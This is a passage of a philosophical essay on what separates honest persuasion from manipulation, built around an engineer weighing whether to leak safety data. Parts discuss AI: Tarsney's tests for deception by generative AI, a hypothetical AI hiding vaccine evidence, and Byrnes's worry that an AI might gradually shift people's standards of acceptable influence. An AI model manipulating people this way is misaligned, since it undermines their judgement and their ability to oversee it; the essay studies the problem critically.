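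Even a better formula would put too much weight on what would have happened anyway. The engineer's old loyalty may have come from ten years of company training. If so, he can learn how much the campaigner changed him by comparing his desires with those he would otherwise have had, and he may well want to know this, but he can't infer that he was better before.

### What he would want if he were fully informed

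Many philosophers have looked instead to idealised desires, which are what a person would want if he were fully informed and reasoned well. Richard Brandt proposed an influential test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). As James Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt calls a desire irrational if it would disappear once the person was vividly aware of the relevant facts, and rational otherwise. To test a desire, the person goes over the available information repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. Nobody may sway him with prestige, praise or blame, rewards, or artificially induced moods. Brandt called this process "cognitive psychotherapy", although it needs no therapist.

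The photograph of the injured child is easier to justify under Brandt's test than under a purely Bayesian standard, because Brandt's test requires facts to be vivid as well as known. But the engineer would also have to picture his own dismissal and his colleagues' anger just as vividly, and the campaigner's evident admiration for whistleblowers would have to play no part in changing his desires.

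Sennett objects that some desires persist after a person learns the facts only because they are stubborn. A compulsive eater may know exactly what he is doing to himself and still want to eat, so by Brandt's definition his desire is rational. Brandt accepted this, saying that people learn some desires too firmly in childhood to lose them. Sennett suggests a third category for desires that the facts neither weaken nor strengthen. The engineer's love of openness and his colleague's indifference to strangers might both belong there, since any number of studies could leave them unchanged.

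Brandt used his test to argue that people who had been through the process would choose a broadly utilitarian moral code. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* makes the related criticism that they would choose it mainly because they were benevolent to begin with. Likewise, seeing the injury figures moves the engineer because he already cares about injuries.

David Lewis's version works better for the compulsive eater. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), Lewis held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He took valuing something to mean desiring to desire it, and ideal conditions to mean having the fullest imaginative acquaintance with it. The eater wants the food but presumably doesn't want to want it, so his craving doesn't make eating a value. The engineer would have to imagine in detail a life in which he cared about openness for its own sake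 and one in which he didn't, and then see whether he wanted to care about it that way.

Peter Railton instead appeals to what a person's fully informed self would advise. According to Yonatan Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), Railton holds that something is good for a person if his fully informed self, considering his actual situation, would want him to want it. This avoids a problem with simply adopting the informed self's own desires. A fully informed engineer would not want to read another study, since he would already know what it said, but he could still want his actual self to read it.

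Shemmer objects that the informed self could not reasonably want the engineer to have a desire that would be irrational for him. Suppose the informed self knows that publication would prevent injuries, but the actual engineer's credence in this is still 0.2, which makes it irrational for him to want to publish. The informed self then has to consider how the engineer could rationally come to want it, and can recommend only a desire that the information that would reach him could support. The informed self is therefore in much the same position as the campaigner, who also had to find a way to get the evidence across.

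### Could anybody be that well informed?

To compare life as a whistleblower with life as a loyal employee, the informed engineer would need to know what each is like. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that one person could know this. If he lives the two lives one after the other and remembers the first, he won't learn what the second is like for somebody who has known nothing else. If he forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, he will have several verdicts, each in effect from a different person, and they may conflict.

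*Against utilitarianism*, a summary of this debate by the writer Gwern, replies that Sobel's argument requires the informed self never to make a mistake, and that no way of judging lives could meet this requirement. Gwern cites a thesis by Stephen Campbell, who compares judging lives to ranking flavours of ice cream, which people do well enough without being exact. If some informed versions of the engineer prefer one life and some prefer the other, we could also conclude that neither life is better for him. That seems reasonable, although it would leave him without advice in the cases where he most wanted it.

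Connie Rosati argues that a person may have no reason to care what his informed self wants. Kurt Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, explains that the informed self may need sympathies the actual person lacks to understand how an action affects other people. The informed version of the indifferent colleague would have to feel for the injured to grasp what happens to them, and so would probably want him to publish. But he might answer that he has no reason to heed an adviser so unlike him. In Norlin's comparison, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover would. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* likewise holds that the ends by which we judge a person's life should not be completely alien to his own.

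Rosati also thinks that someone able to appreciate both a sympathetic life and a callous one from the inside would have to be so changeable that he had no settled character on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that her arguments apply only to full information. We could ask instead what a person would want if he knew everything he was capable of knowing. This meets both objections, but if the colleague can't feel for strangers, he would still be indifferent to them under this test.

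David Enoch questions why we should idealise. We check that a watch has a working battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, better information makes a desire more trustworthy if the desire is supposed to track something independent of it. The engineer's desire to publish depends on an independent fact, whether publication prevents injuries. It is much less clear what his love of openness for its own sake is supposed to track, and so why it should count for more if he still has it after a course of reading.

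Even if he could learn everything, the result might depend on the order in which he learned it. The order of the studies doesn't affect his credence, because Bayes' rule multiplies the same ratios in any order. But the order may matter for experiences that change how much he cares. Suppose his credence has settled at 0.4, and he is going to visit both the family of an injured child and a former colleague who lost everything after a leak. Whichever visit comes first changes the weight he gives to injuries by 0.5, up or down, and the second changes it by only 0.25, because by then he is harder to sway.

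| Order of visits | Weight he gives to injuries | Value of publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Family, then colleague | 1 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 1.25 | +2.0 |
| Colleague, then family | 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | −1.2 |

He has met the same people and knows the same facts in both cases, but he publishes only in the first. In the discussion under Byrnes's essay, one reader describes a similar problem, in which experiences make somebody care more for cats or for dogs, and suggests averaging over the possible histories. Averaging would give the engineer a weight of 1 and make publishing worth +0.4. But somebody has to decide which histories to include and how much each should count, and a different choice could easily change the answer.

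There may also be no natural point at which to stop giving a person more information. Don Loeb, another critic cited by Gwern, worries that people's judgements of what is good for them would keep changing as they learned more. If we stopped at the science of a person's own day, what was good for him would depend implausibly on when he lived.

### Conditions that people could really be in

*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney 2024) lowers the standard enough that researchers could come close to testing it. A person is in "semi-ideal" conditions for a question or choice if he has been shown all the relevant information available to humanity, such as what is on the public internet, and has had enough time to think it over. Tarsney doesn't assume that the person reasons well or reaches the right answer. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move a person's beliefs further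 from those he would endorse under these conditions, and manipulative if it tends to move his choice further from the one he would endorse. To endorse a belief or choice is to approve it as appropriate for his actual situation, which is close to Railton's idea of an adviser.

By this test, the campaigner both deceived and manipulated the engineer when she showed him only the four favourable studies, which took him from 0.2 to 0.56, because all ten would have left him at 0.10. When seven of the ten were favourable and she showed him everything, she took him to 0.56, exactly where he would have been under semi-ideal conditions. If she had been so persuasive in that second case that he went to 0.95, she would have misled him, because he would have ended up further from 0.56 than he started.

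Tarsney uses the person's own informed judgement, rather than the truth or the objective good, because he wants to rule out paternalism. An AI that aimed only to leave people with justified beliefs might hide real evidence about a vaccine's side effects so that they keep believing, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe. Under Tarsney's test, the old engineer in effect decides, but only after reading everything.

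The test depends only on where a statement leads, not on how it gets there. Suppose seven of the ten real studies are favourable, but the campaigner forges four to save herself the trouble of finding them. The engineer ends at 0.56, where the real record would have taken him, so by Tarsney's definition she hasn't misled him, though the engineer would surely disagree. Tarsney accepts this kind of consequence in a gentler case. If an adviser is so reliable that people follow it without thinking, and they would endorse their choices on reflection, he sees no manipulation.

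Limiting the test to available information creates another gap. Suppose the firm tells its customers that a product is safe, the public record agrees, and the only evidence of a fault is in the secret test data. The firm has moved its customers towards what they would believe under semi-ideal conditions, so by this definition it has not deceived them. This matters less for the AI systems Tarsney has in mind, which learn mostly from public text, but anyone who knows more than the public does could mislead people in the same way and it would not count as deception.

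To apply the test to an AI model, researchers would compare what people believed at the start, what they believed after talking to the model, and what they endorsed after a long investigation. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of work for a single model, so he proposes training AI systems to add missing context to other systems' output. Such a system might note in the campaigner's folder that there were six more studies.

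### An influencer who doesn't mind the answer

We could instead judge the influencer's aims, and require her to inform the engineer without caring which desire he ends up with. If she has no preference, she can't have chosen her evidence to steer him toward one. Byrnes thinks this rule fits ordinary intuitions fairly well. The original campaigner breaks it even if she compiled her folder honestly, because she wanted the engineer to publish from the start.

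Applied strictly, the rule condemns teaching. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) reports that some researchers class all intentional influence as manipulative. It gives the example of a program that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises. The program's purpose is to change what the student believes, and it would be useless if it didn't try to.

Byrnes objects that nobody can explain a new and surprising idea well without caring whether the listener understands it. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused, thinks of another example and tries again. Byrnes wants AI systems to do this for human researchers, who may need to hear unwelcome things about the dangers of AI. But beliefs and desires are linked, so an adviser who works hard to change what people understand is also working to change what they want.

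One reader of the essay replies that an adviser can help people understand an argument without trying to make them accept its conclusion. If they fully followed the argument and still dismissed it, perhaps out of prejudice, the adviser would not look for a way round that prejudice. We could test the campaigner in the same way. Suppose the engineer misreads an unfavourable study and thinks it supports publication. The campaigner will correct him if she cares about his understanding, even though this makes him less likely to publish, but if she corrects only the mistakes that hurt her case, she is trying to get him to publish.

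I think this is a good answer to Byrnes because it lets the campaigner hope that the engineer will publish while holding her to a rule about how she treats his mistakes. She could still do harm while following the rule. Another reader points out that a sincere conspiracy theorist also wants people to understand, and may feel no different from how an expert does.

Another test suggested in the same discussion is whether the outcome depends on who is listening. It does with the honest studies, which persuade the engineer but not his three colleagues. If the campaigner adjusted her methods to each of them until all four published, we could predict the result from her aims without knowing anything about the four. Such predictability is a useful warning sign, but people sometimes agree for good reasons, as when everyone in a room leaves after being told that the building is on fire.

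### Asking the engineer

Perhaps the standard should be whether the engineer himself endorses the change and the way it came about. His approval afterwards is weak evidence because, as Byrnes notes, someone who has been brainwashed will by definition be very happy about it in hindsight. So we should ask him beforehand, and about the method rather than the result. The day before the meeting, he rejects publishing, but he might readily accept having his mind changed by ten sound studies. He would not accept being kept awake until he gave in. Even with his old desires, then, he can approve of a process that leads to a result he rejects.

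A reply to Byrnes develops this idea from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which says that a person should trust his own future opinions:

P(claim, given that I will later have a credence of x in it) = x

If the engineer learned tonight that reading the studies would move him to 0.5 tomorrow, he should move to 0.5 now. But if he learned that getting drunk would move him to 0.5, he should stay at 0.2. The reply calls a change "legitimate" if it comes from a process whose results the person trusts in this way, and extends the idea to desires. Many people expect that they would enjoy heroin and want more if they tried it, but refuse it because they don't regard that as a legitimate way to acquire a desire. The reply gives no account of what makes a process legitimate, beyond an expectation that the answer will be as complicated as human values.

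Prior consent can also be an unreliable standard. One reader argues that influence is guidance or therapy when people consent to having their desires changed. Another answers that quite a few people who willingly go to a coach or therapist later feel that he manipulated them. They consented to what they expected him to do, which may not be what he did.

Byrnes worries most about changes to the standards of approval. An AI might follow people's views about acceptable influence at every step while slowly shifting those views. The campaigner could likewise persuade the engineer to publish first injury data, then the firm's internal letters about injuries, and finally his colleagues' private messages. He would approve of each step by the standards he had just acquired, though at the start the last step would have appalled him. Asking for his approval only at the beginning would prevent this,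 but it would also stop him from ever learning better standards.

The reader who proposed averaging over histories describes a possible solution, based on their understanding of work at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. Before an AI acts, it should consider the person's future selves under each of its possible actions, and act only if those selves would approve on the whole. A brainwashed engineer approves of his brainwashing, but the versions of him who escaped it would be horrified by it. If the campaigner had sent him honest studies, the versions who never received them would probably have no complaint. This test is harder for the campaigner to cheat than one that asks only the person she has changed. Like averaging, it still depends on how much weight each possible self gets, and the reader expects it to fail for sufficiently powerful AI.

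### Does the distinction depend on free will?

Byrnes suspects that all these standards fail because people's idea of manipulation is confused. He thinks they imagine that a free choice starts with the person who makes it and has no earlier cause. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, they trace the act back through Ahmed to Bob's free will and say that Bob manipulated him. But every choice has earlier causes, including the chooser's upbringing, biology and surroundings. The better an adviser can predict a person, the less sense it makes to ask whether that person's choice was his own. Byrnes also says that people tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. He concludes that manipulation may have no exact definition, or at least none that would reliably restrain a very capable AI.

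He is right that uncaused choice can't separate the honest studies from the forged ones, since either would cause the engineer to publish. But several readers reply that we don't need uncaused choice to draw the distinction. One describes deception using only beliefs, preferences and predictable effects. A speaker says false or partial things, and the listener predictably forms a wrong belief and acts on it in a way that serves the speaker. Another says a choice is free when it is explained mainly by the person's own psychology rather than by somebody else's scheming. A third treats the will as a desire for what a person rationally judges to be good, so counsel helps him see the good more clearly and manipulation leads him away from it.

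Byrnes answers that the idea of free will affects how people use these words even when they don't mention it. He also grants that a confused everyday idea can be close to a clear one, so his claim is narrower than it first appears. It still allows a distinction based on what the engineer's decision depends on. His decision depends on the studies if the campaigner shows him all of them, but on her wishes if she forges them. That would still be true if all his choices had earlier causes and she could predict every one of them.

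His doubt has more force when the influence reaches final desires. The engineer's love of openness has no obvious basis comparable to the studies on which his credence depends. He could reason perfectly well both before and after acquiring it, and full information might not change his attitude in either case. He can say in its favour that he came to it by a process he would have accepted beforehand. That gives him some protection against the campaigner, provided she did not influence which processes he accepts.

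## Does the line hold if moral claims state no facts?

The studies show roughly how many injuries publication would prevent. They don't show that preventing those injuries would benefit society, or that this matters more than the engineer's promise to keep the data secret. Set out in full, the campaigner's case might run:

1. Publishing the data would prevent injuries.
2. Preventing those injuries would benefit society.
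3. The benefit outweighs the promise of secrecy.
4. So the engineer ought to publish.

The studies are evidence only for the first claim. They changed c in the engineer's sum, 16c − 6, but the 16 and the 6 were his own. If those numbers only reflect his attitudes, and no facts make one set of attitudes correct, it is hard to see how anyone could give him evidence for the second and third claims. A campaigner who argued for those claims would be trying to make his attitudes match hers, and he might wonder how that differs from manipulation.

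### What moral words do

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson thought that moral words mainly express the speaker's attitudes and invite the hearer to share them. His best-known statement of this theory, called emotivism, is *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937). One of his examples is a munitions maker who declares that war is good. If he meant only that he approved of war, everyone would believe him and he would have no need to insist. If he meant that most people approved, a poll could prove him wrong. But on learning that few did, he might insist even harder, because he would have more minds to change. Stevenson compared the difference between earlier theories and his own to that between "describing a desert and irrigating it".

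People can therefore disagree in belief or in attitude. They disagree in belief when their beliefs can't both be true. They disagree in attitude when their attitudes can't both be satisfied and at least one of them wants the other's attitude to change. Suppose one friend wants to go to the cinema and the other to a concert. Each tries to change what the other wants by offering a fact. The first points out that the film stars Greta Garbo, and the second points out that Toscanini is conducting.

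Moral arguments often work the same way. In *Facts and Values* (1963), Stevenson describes a union and a company arguing over whether workers ought to get higher pay. They may disagree about the cost of living and the company's profits, and settling those questions may settle the argument. But wages fifty years ago are irrelevant, because knowing them would change neither side's attitude. The argument also ends if the company comes to favour higher pay, even if the two sides still disagree about the cost of living.

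Suppose the engineer argues with a colleague who takes promises more seriously than he does. Both put the chance of a benefit at 0.5 and value the benefit at 16, but she counts the loss from publishing as 10 where he counts it as 6. Publishing is worth +2 to him and −2 to her. If a further study produced a result twice as likely if there is a benefit as if there is none, both would raise their estimate of the chance to 0.67. Publishing would then be worth about +4.7 to him and +0.7 to her, so they would agree on publishing, although she would still care more about promises. But if she counted the loss as 20, publishing would be worth −4 to her even if she were certain of the benefit, so no study of injuries could persuade her to publish.

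Stevenson thought that some real disagreements are like this. He imagined a sympathetic man and a cold one who know everything about the effects of a public dole and still disagree about whether it would be good. He didn't claim to know how common such cases are.

### Reasons and persuasion

Stevenson called a method of changing attitudes rational if it works by giving reasons, which change what a person believes. He called methods that use language in other ways persuasive. (Elsewhere in the discussion of the engineer, "persuasion" covers both.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* lists metaphor, tone of voice and repetition among the persuasive methods. For instance, somebody says Jones did the right thing and, when asked why, answers that Jones did his duty. The answer repeats the praise in different words without adding any fact about what Jones did.

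The sympathetic man could use persuasion on the cold one by describing the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the cold man comes to feel for them. Stevenson saw no reason to scorn this, since he thought that people's characters grow only through such contact with others. He also thought that reasons and persuasion usually occur together in practice. According to the encyclopedia entry *Stevenson, Charles L. (1908–1979)*, some critics accused him of wanting to replace moral reasoning with propaganda, but he claimed only that rational methods have limits and that persuasion also plays a part when people use them.

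Stevenson held that even a rational method doesn't prove a moral conclusion. If someone says "Close the door" and adds "We'll catch cold", the second remark is a reason for the first, but it doesn't make an order true or probable. Likewise, the injury studies neither entail that the engineer ought to publish nor make it probable. They affect whether he approves of publishing only because he already disapproves of injuries. Stevenson called this relation between reasons and moral conclusions "nonlogical". On his view, the step from the campaigner's first claim to the fourth is a change in the engineer's attitudes, which the studies help to cause.

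### Who gets to say "benefit society"?

People use the phrase "benefit society" both to describe something and to praise it. A speaker can keep the praise and change the description, which Stevenson called a persuasive definition. He imagined a community in which "culture" meant wide reading and knowledge of the arts, and in time became a compliment. Someone who cared more about imagination then announced that the "true" meaning of "culture" was imaginative sensitivity. This speaker was using the word's favorable sense to get people to admire imagination more and reading less, rather than reporting how they used the word.

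The campaigner and the firm's lawyer could argue over the phrase "benefit society" in the same way. Suppose she uses it to mean fewer injuries and better-informed customers, while he uses it to mean better-informed customers and secure jobs. They agree that publication would reduce injuries and inform customers but cost jobs. When she says publication would benefit society and he says it wouldn't, each is right by their own definition. They may then argue about what "really" benefits society, but further study of the three effects couldn't settle that, because they already agree about them.

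Evidence can still help indirectly. If the lawyer learned that the same fault was injuring workers at the plants that provided the jobs, he might stop wanting to count those jobs as a benefit. Stevenson allowed for this, but he also thought two people could know every relevant consequence and still define the word differently.

A persuasive definition works partly because it looks like a harmless clarification. The word being defined is vague enough that its meaning can shift without the hearer noticing, so the definition would often count as hidden influence. The engineer can protect himself by asking the campaigner which effects she is counting. He can then check each one against the evidence and decide for himself how much it matters. But he may also have learned something from the definition. Nineteenth-century critics who called Alexander Pope "not a poet" were trying to lower his standing,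 and Stevenson observes that they were also pointing to features that most poetry has and Pope's lacks.

### MacIntyre's charge

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that emotivism leaves no genuine difference between manipulative and non-manipulative relations. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Following Kant, we treat a person as an end when we offer him what we think are good reasons and leave him to judge them. We treat him as a means when we use whatever will get him to do what we want.
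2. To judge the reasons, he needs impersonal standards, which hold whatever either party happens to feel.
3. If emotivism is true, moral judgements only express the speaker's attitudes and try to change the hearer's, and there are no impersonal moral standards.
4. So when the campaigner tells the engineer that he ought to publish, she can only be trying to bring his attitudes into line with hers. She may sincerely believe that she is appealing to something more, but she is mistaken.
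5. If nobody can do anything else with a moral argument, people who argue about morals always treat each other as means.

MacIntyre thought that people in modern societies had come to use moral words as if emotivism were right about their meaning, though he didn't think it was. His example of such a person is the bureaucratic manager, who treats ends as neutral and cares about efficiency, according to johnnyphilosophy's reading notes, *After Virtue, Chapter 3* (2025). The head of the engineer's division would fit this description if she asked only which message would keep her staff quiet, and never whether they had reason to keep quiet.

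MacIntyre also thought that this way of arguing breeds suspicion. According to an outline of the book from Dallas Baptist University, the two sides in a modern moral debate start from premises with no common ground, but speak as if they were appealing to impersonal standards. Each side then accuses the other of manipulation and of hiding its real motives. The engineer who starts from injuries and the colleague who starts from promises could easily come to suspect each other of this.

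### What an emotivist can keep

The charge doesn't apply to the studies. Emotivists can accept impersonal standards for factual claims even though they deny that there are any for moral claims. Stevenson thought that the methods of science were the only rational way to support a belief. The engineer could judge the studies by those standards whatever the campaigner felt about them, and she didn't have to change his values.

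Stevenson's distinction also doesn't need moral facts, because it concerns how an influence works. Whether the engineer's attitude changed because he believed something new is a question for psychology. But the distinction doesn't separate a forged study from the honest ones. Stevenson counted as a reason any factual statement that the speaker thinks likely to alter attitudes, and he added that a reason need not be valid. A forged study would count, since it too changes the engineer's attitude by changing his beliefs. To tell them apart, an emotivist must also ask whether the engineer's belief depends on what researchers found or on what the campaigner wanted him to think. That is also a factual question, and the emotivist can answer it without deciding whether any moral claim is true.

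The fourth step of MacIntyre's argument also seems too quick. In an essay in *Facts and Values*, Stevenson describes a man who is deciding alone whether something is right. He half approves and half disapproves, so he thinks about the consequences until his attitudes "speak with one voice". The engineer could have done this in a library with the same ten studies, and nobody would have been using him as a means. The process doesn't seem to become manipulation just because the campaigner brought him the studies. She may also be willing to change her own attitudes during the conversation, as Stevenson thought people in moral arguments often are.

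MacIntyre's charge is much stronger against what the campaigner might do to the colleague who counts the loss as 20. If the two agree on all the facts, Stevenson has no rational method left to offer. The campaigner can describe the victims more vividly, or redefine "loyalty" to include loyalty to customers. An emotivist can also distinguish doing this openly and listening to the answer from waiting until the colleague is exhausted. But he can't say that the open appeal shows the colleague a standard by which her weighing of promises is mistaken, and MacIntyre thinks treating her as an end requires this.

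### Condemning manipulation without moral facts

Describing how two influences differ doesn't tell us which is wrong. Stevenson kept describing an influence separate from judging it. He explained how the munitions maker used the word "good", then remarked that a reader who called the man's influence bad would be expressing disapproval, and that he would gladly join the reader in this at another time.

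Simon Blackburn, a later expressivist, holds that moral judgements express attitudes, but he tries to show that people can still say everything they ordinarily want to say about right and wrong. On this view, "It is wrong to forge studies" expresses a moral attitude, and so does "It would still be wrong if everyone approved of it." Someone who says the second disapproves of forgery even in an imagined world where everyone approves of it. An expressivist can say this without contradicting his theory, because the theory is about what it is to think something wrong, not what makes it wrong.

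Brand Blanshard imagined a rabbit that has spent days in agony in a trap. He objected that on Stevenson's emotivist theory, its suffering wouldn't be bad until somebody disapproved of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that an emotivist can disapprove of suffering that nobody has noticed. An emotivist can likewise condemn the manipulation of a man who never finds out and would not have minded if he had.

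An expressivist can also say that some reasons are bad. Suppose a man turns against socialised medicine because supporting it would get him expelled from his favourite club. Richard Brandt objected that if a reason is whatever changes attitudes, this man's reason is as relevant as any other. Stevenson replied that calling it irrelevant means saying that it ought not to influence him, which is a further moral judgement. He didn't think this led to an endless search for justification, since people start from attitudes they already trust and use reasons to correct them. So when the engineer says that photographs shouldn't have counted for so much in his decision, he is taking a moral position on how people should make up their minds, and he may have good grounds for it among his other attitudes.

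He may also think that he could be wrong. Blackburn explains this as the thought that some improvement in his outlook might lead him to change his mind. Andy Egan objected in 2007 that, on this explanation, the engineer can't coherently suspect that one of his attitudes is mistaken if it would survive every change he regards as an improvement. Yet he can suspect this of a colleague whose attitudes are just as stable. This would be awkward for two people who disagree about where manipulation begins.

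Suppose the campaigner says, "If publishing prevents injuries, you ought to publish. It does prevent them. So you ought to publish." The argument looks valid. But in the first sentence she doesn't tell him to publish or express approval of it, because "you ought to publish" comes after an "if". If those words mean something different in the conclusion, the argument fails. This is the Frege-Geach problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "perhaps the most pressing objection" to theories of this kind. Expressivists have tried to show that someone who accepts her premises and rejects her conclusion has attitudes that clash. Unless an account like this succeeds, they can't explain how she could persuade him by a valid moral argument, as opposed to a list of facts.

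So Blackburn can draw the line between manipulation and acceptable influence wherever a realist would, and condemn manipulation just as firmly. But he can't prove that manipulation is wrong to somebody whose attitudes differ from his even at the most basic level.

### Showing someone a moral reason

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's attitudes. If they are right, the campaigner may be able to show the engineer that the benefit outweighs his promise, much as she showed him the studies. She might ask whether a nurse should warn patients about a faulty pump even though she promised her hospital to keep quiet. If he says yes, she can ask how his own promise differs. A realist would say that he may then discover a truth about promises, which he can check by considering other cases.

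The Gifford Lectures' *The Linguistic Retreat from Emotivism* makes a realist objection to emotivism, that it allows reasons for the descriptive part of a value judgement but none for the emotive part. Stevenson answers that there are reasons for approving as well as for believing. Someone who favours socialised medicine can support his approval by pointing to better public health and less worry for the poor. But these facts support it only by connecting socialised medicine with other things he approves of, and a realist wants a reason that would hold even for someone who approved of none of them.

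Stevenson also argued against identifying goodness with any property that science could study. Borrowing from G. E. Moore, he said that however much we know about a thing's properties, we can still sensibly ask whether it is good. The encyclopedia entry *Emotive Theory of Ethics* points out that two terms can differ in meaning and still name the same property. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. Perhaps benefiting society is likewise the same thing as helping people live longer, healthier lives. If so, the injury studies are evidence for the campaigner's second claim as well as her first.

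The studies still wouldn't be evidence for the third claim, and it isn't clear what would be. We could give them a likelihood ratio for the first claim, but it is much harder to say how our observations would differ depending on whether preventing injuries outweighs keeping a promise. Gilbert Harman made a similar point in 1977, when he argued that we can explain people's moral judgements by their psychology and upbringing, without supposing that the judgements are true. Realists reply that moral facts do explain things, as when a law's injustice causes a revolt. They can also treat the engineer's judgement about the nurse as evidence, but then they need some reason to think that his moral judgements are reliable, and his colleague may judge the nurse's case differently.

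Stevenson distrusted appeals to self-evidence. He said that when philosophers reported what reason revealed, it seemed to have been revealed only by their own reason. He also doubted that a moral truth of this kind would matter to people unless it engaged their attitudes. They might accept the proof that something was good and then "take a special pride" in doing the opposite. A realist can answer that such people are unreasonable, but this would not give the campaigner a way to change their attitudes.

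Moral facts would not be enough to separate persuasion from manipulation either. Suppose it is true that safety outweighs secrecy, and the campaigner gets the engineer to believe it by wearing him down with nightly telephone calls. His belief is true, but she hasn't shown him that it is. A realist, like an emotivist, therefore has to ask how the influence worked. He can still keep the part of the distinction that MacIntyre thought emotivism had destroyed, because he can say that the nurse's case gave the engineer a reason and the telephone calls did not, whatever the campaigner or the engineer felt. He can also say that the colleague who counts the loss as 20 may be making a mistake. But if the colleague has considered the nurse's case and still sees no reason to publish, the campaigner has no more studies to show her. The campaigner can look for a better comparison or leave the colleague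 to her own judgement.

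## Can honest persuasion do wrong, and who answers for what follows?

Suppose the campaigner shows the engineer all ten studies, tells him that she wants him to publish, and has no hidden motive. His credence in the benefit rises to 0.56, as it should. He publishes, the firm dismisses him, and its lawyers sue. He can't complain that she misled him, but he may feel that she had no right to bring him the folder, or that she should have warned him of the consequences. The firm may also want to hold her responsible.

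### Good reasons at the wrong moment

Paternalism means substituting your judgement for somebody else's on a matter that is up to them, usually for their own good. Most writers on the subject contrast it with giving reasons. In an example from Seana Shiffrin, a man asks an acquaintance to help him with some carpentry, and she thinks he should learn to manage alone. She decides for him if she refuses for that reason without telling him, but she leaves the decision with him if she explains and he comes to agree.

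The philosopher George Tsai argued in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) that giving reasons can be paternalistic too. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, retells his main case. Claire has offers from law schools and philosophy programmes, and a month to choose. Her father, Peter, thinks philosophy would be a serious mistake. He doubts that she will consider everything she should, and he isn't open to changing his mind. That same evening he shows her income statistics, placement data and testimonials from women in both professions, and makes clear that he wants her to choose law.

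Everything Peter shows her may be true and relevant. Tsai objects that he acts because he distrusts her ability to find and weigh reasons, that he lets her see this distrust, and that he takes away her chance to work through the question herself. This makes her choice of profession less her own, whichever one she picks.

*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to Tsai, accepts that persuasion of this kind can be wrong, but attributes the wrong to its going against the person's will. The two explanations would lead to different verdicts if Claire had asked her father for everything he could find. She would have lost the same chance to think alone, but he would have been doing what she wanted. Bondy (2024) argues in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?* that Peter's case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. That may be right, but many people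 who offer good evidence fall short of that ideal, and their listeners still have grounds for complaint.

Galley objects to things Peter could have done differently while still trying to persuade her. He could have pointed out one article she might have missed, told her the choice was hers, and listened to her case for philosophy. Some distrust is unavoidable, since nobody tries to persuade a person whose judgement on the matter they trust completely, but it takes much less distrust to think that someone hasn't seen the evidence than to think they couldn't weigh it.

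Keeping quiet can be just as insulting. Galley imagines David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, who meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress. She plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she believes the government has falsified the science. David has his arguments ready but doesn't use them because he thinks she can't follow them. Galley considers this paternalistic even though David does nothing to her. By the same reasoning, a campaigner who didn't try to persuade the engineer because she thought loyal employees wouldn't listen to arguments would be insulting him.

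Tsai's account fits Peter better than it fits the campaigner, because Peter was worried about Claire's own good and the campaigner is thinking of strangers. Shiffrin allows paternalism to extend beyond a person's welfare to anything properly his to control, and Galley includes a person's moral judgements. Even so, the campaigner pre-empted very little. The engineer had kept the secret for years and hadn't asked himself whether he should until she raised the question. She would come closer to Peter's fault if the engineer had already started reading about injuries and she turned up that night with the answer. She could also commit it during the month before he published, by sending him replies to doubts he was still thinking through.

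### Who is she to ask?

Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, conclude that rational persuasion can be "pro tanto" wrong, or wrong unless something outweighs it. In their example, Bertha has just discovered an unplanned pregnancy and is unsure whether to end it. Alice, an acquaintance, has a strong opinion and reasons that Bertha would find convincing. Alice intrudes if she offers them at once and unasked. Waiting until Bertha has decided and told her partner may be even more disrespectful, because it implies that Bertha has chosen badly. A close friend could say things that Alice can't, so having good reasons doesn't by itself make someone the right person to offer them.

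The campaigner is a stranger, and the engineer arguably settled the matter when he signed his contract. Both facts would count heavily against her if his decision were as personal as Bertha's. But his silence still affects the customers who may be injured, so it seems fair for an outsider to raise it with him. She has less standing to tell him how much he should give up for them. Mitchell and Douglas note that a habitual liar is in no position to blame a friend for lying. A campaigner who once kept her own employer's secrets to protect her pension would be in a similar position if she pressed the engineer to risk his pension, although her past would not weaken her studies as evidence.

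Persuasion can also take away the personal benefits of an old belief. Marshall's *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* concerns beliefs that people maintain largely for personal reasons, such as keeping their friends, while taking pride in having reasoned their way to them. Suppose the engineer believes that his firm already does all it can about safety. His friends work there, and he thinks the belief comes from his expertise. If the campaigner ignores how giving it up would hurt him socially, she is insensitive. If she tells him that he believes it because of his friends, she insults his reasoning. If she says nothing but arranges for him to meet likeable whistleblowers so that he will feel less alone, she is influencing him behind his back.

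She could perhaps avoid the disrespect by asking him what he would find hard about changing his mind and letting him answer. Marshall allows that a person's fully informed consent can remove the disrespect entirely. He thinks persuasion without such consent is often justified too, but that it still leaves something morally unresolved, which may include the persuaded person's reasonable resentment and the persuader's duty to make amends. His argument relies on psychological claims about why people keep their beliefs, and he admits that some of the research behind them is uncertain.

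### What he stands to lose

The engineer estimates that he loses 6 units by publishing and that the good it does, if any, is worth 16 to him. Other people receive nearly all of that good. The campaigner also wants that good, but she risks much less than he does.

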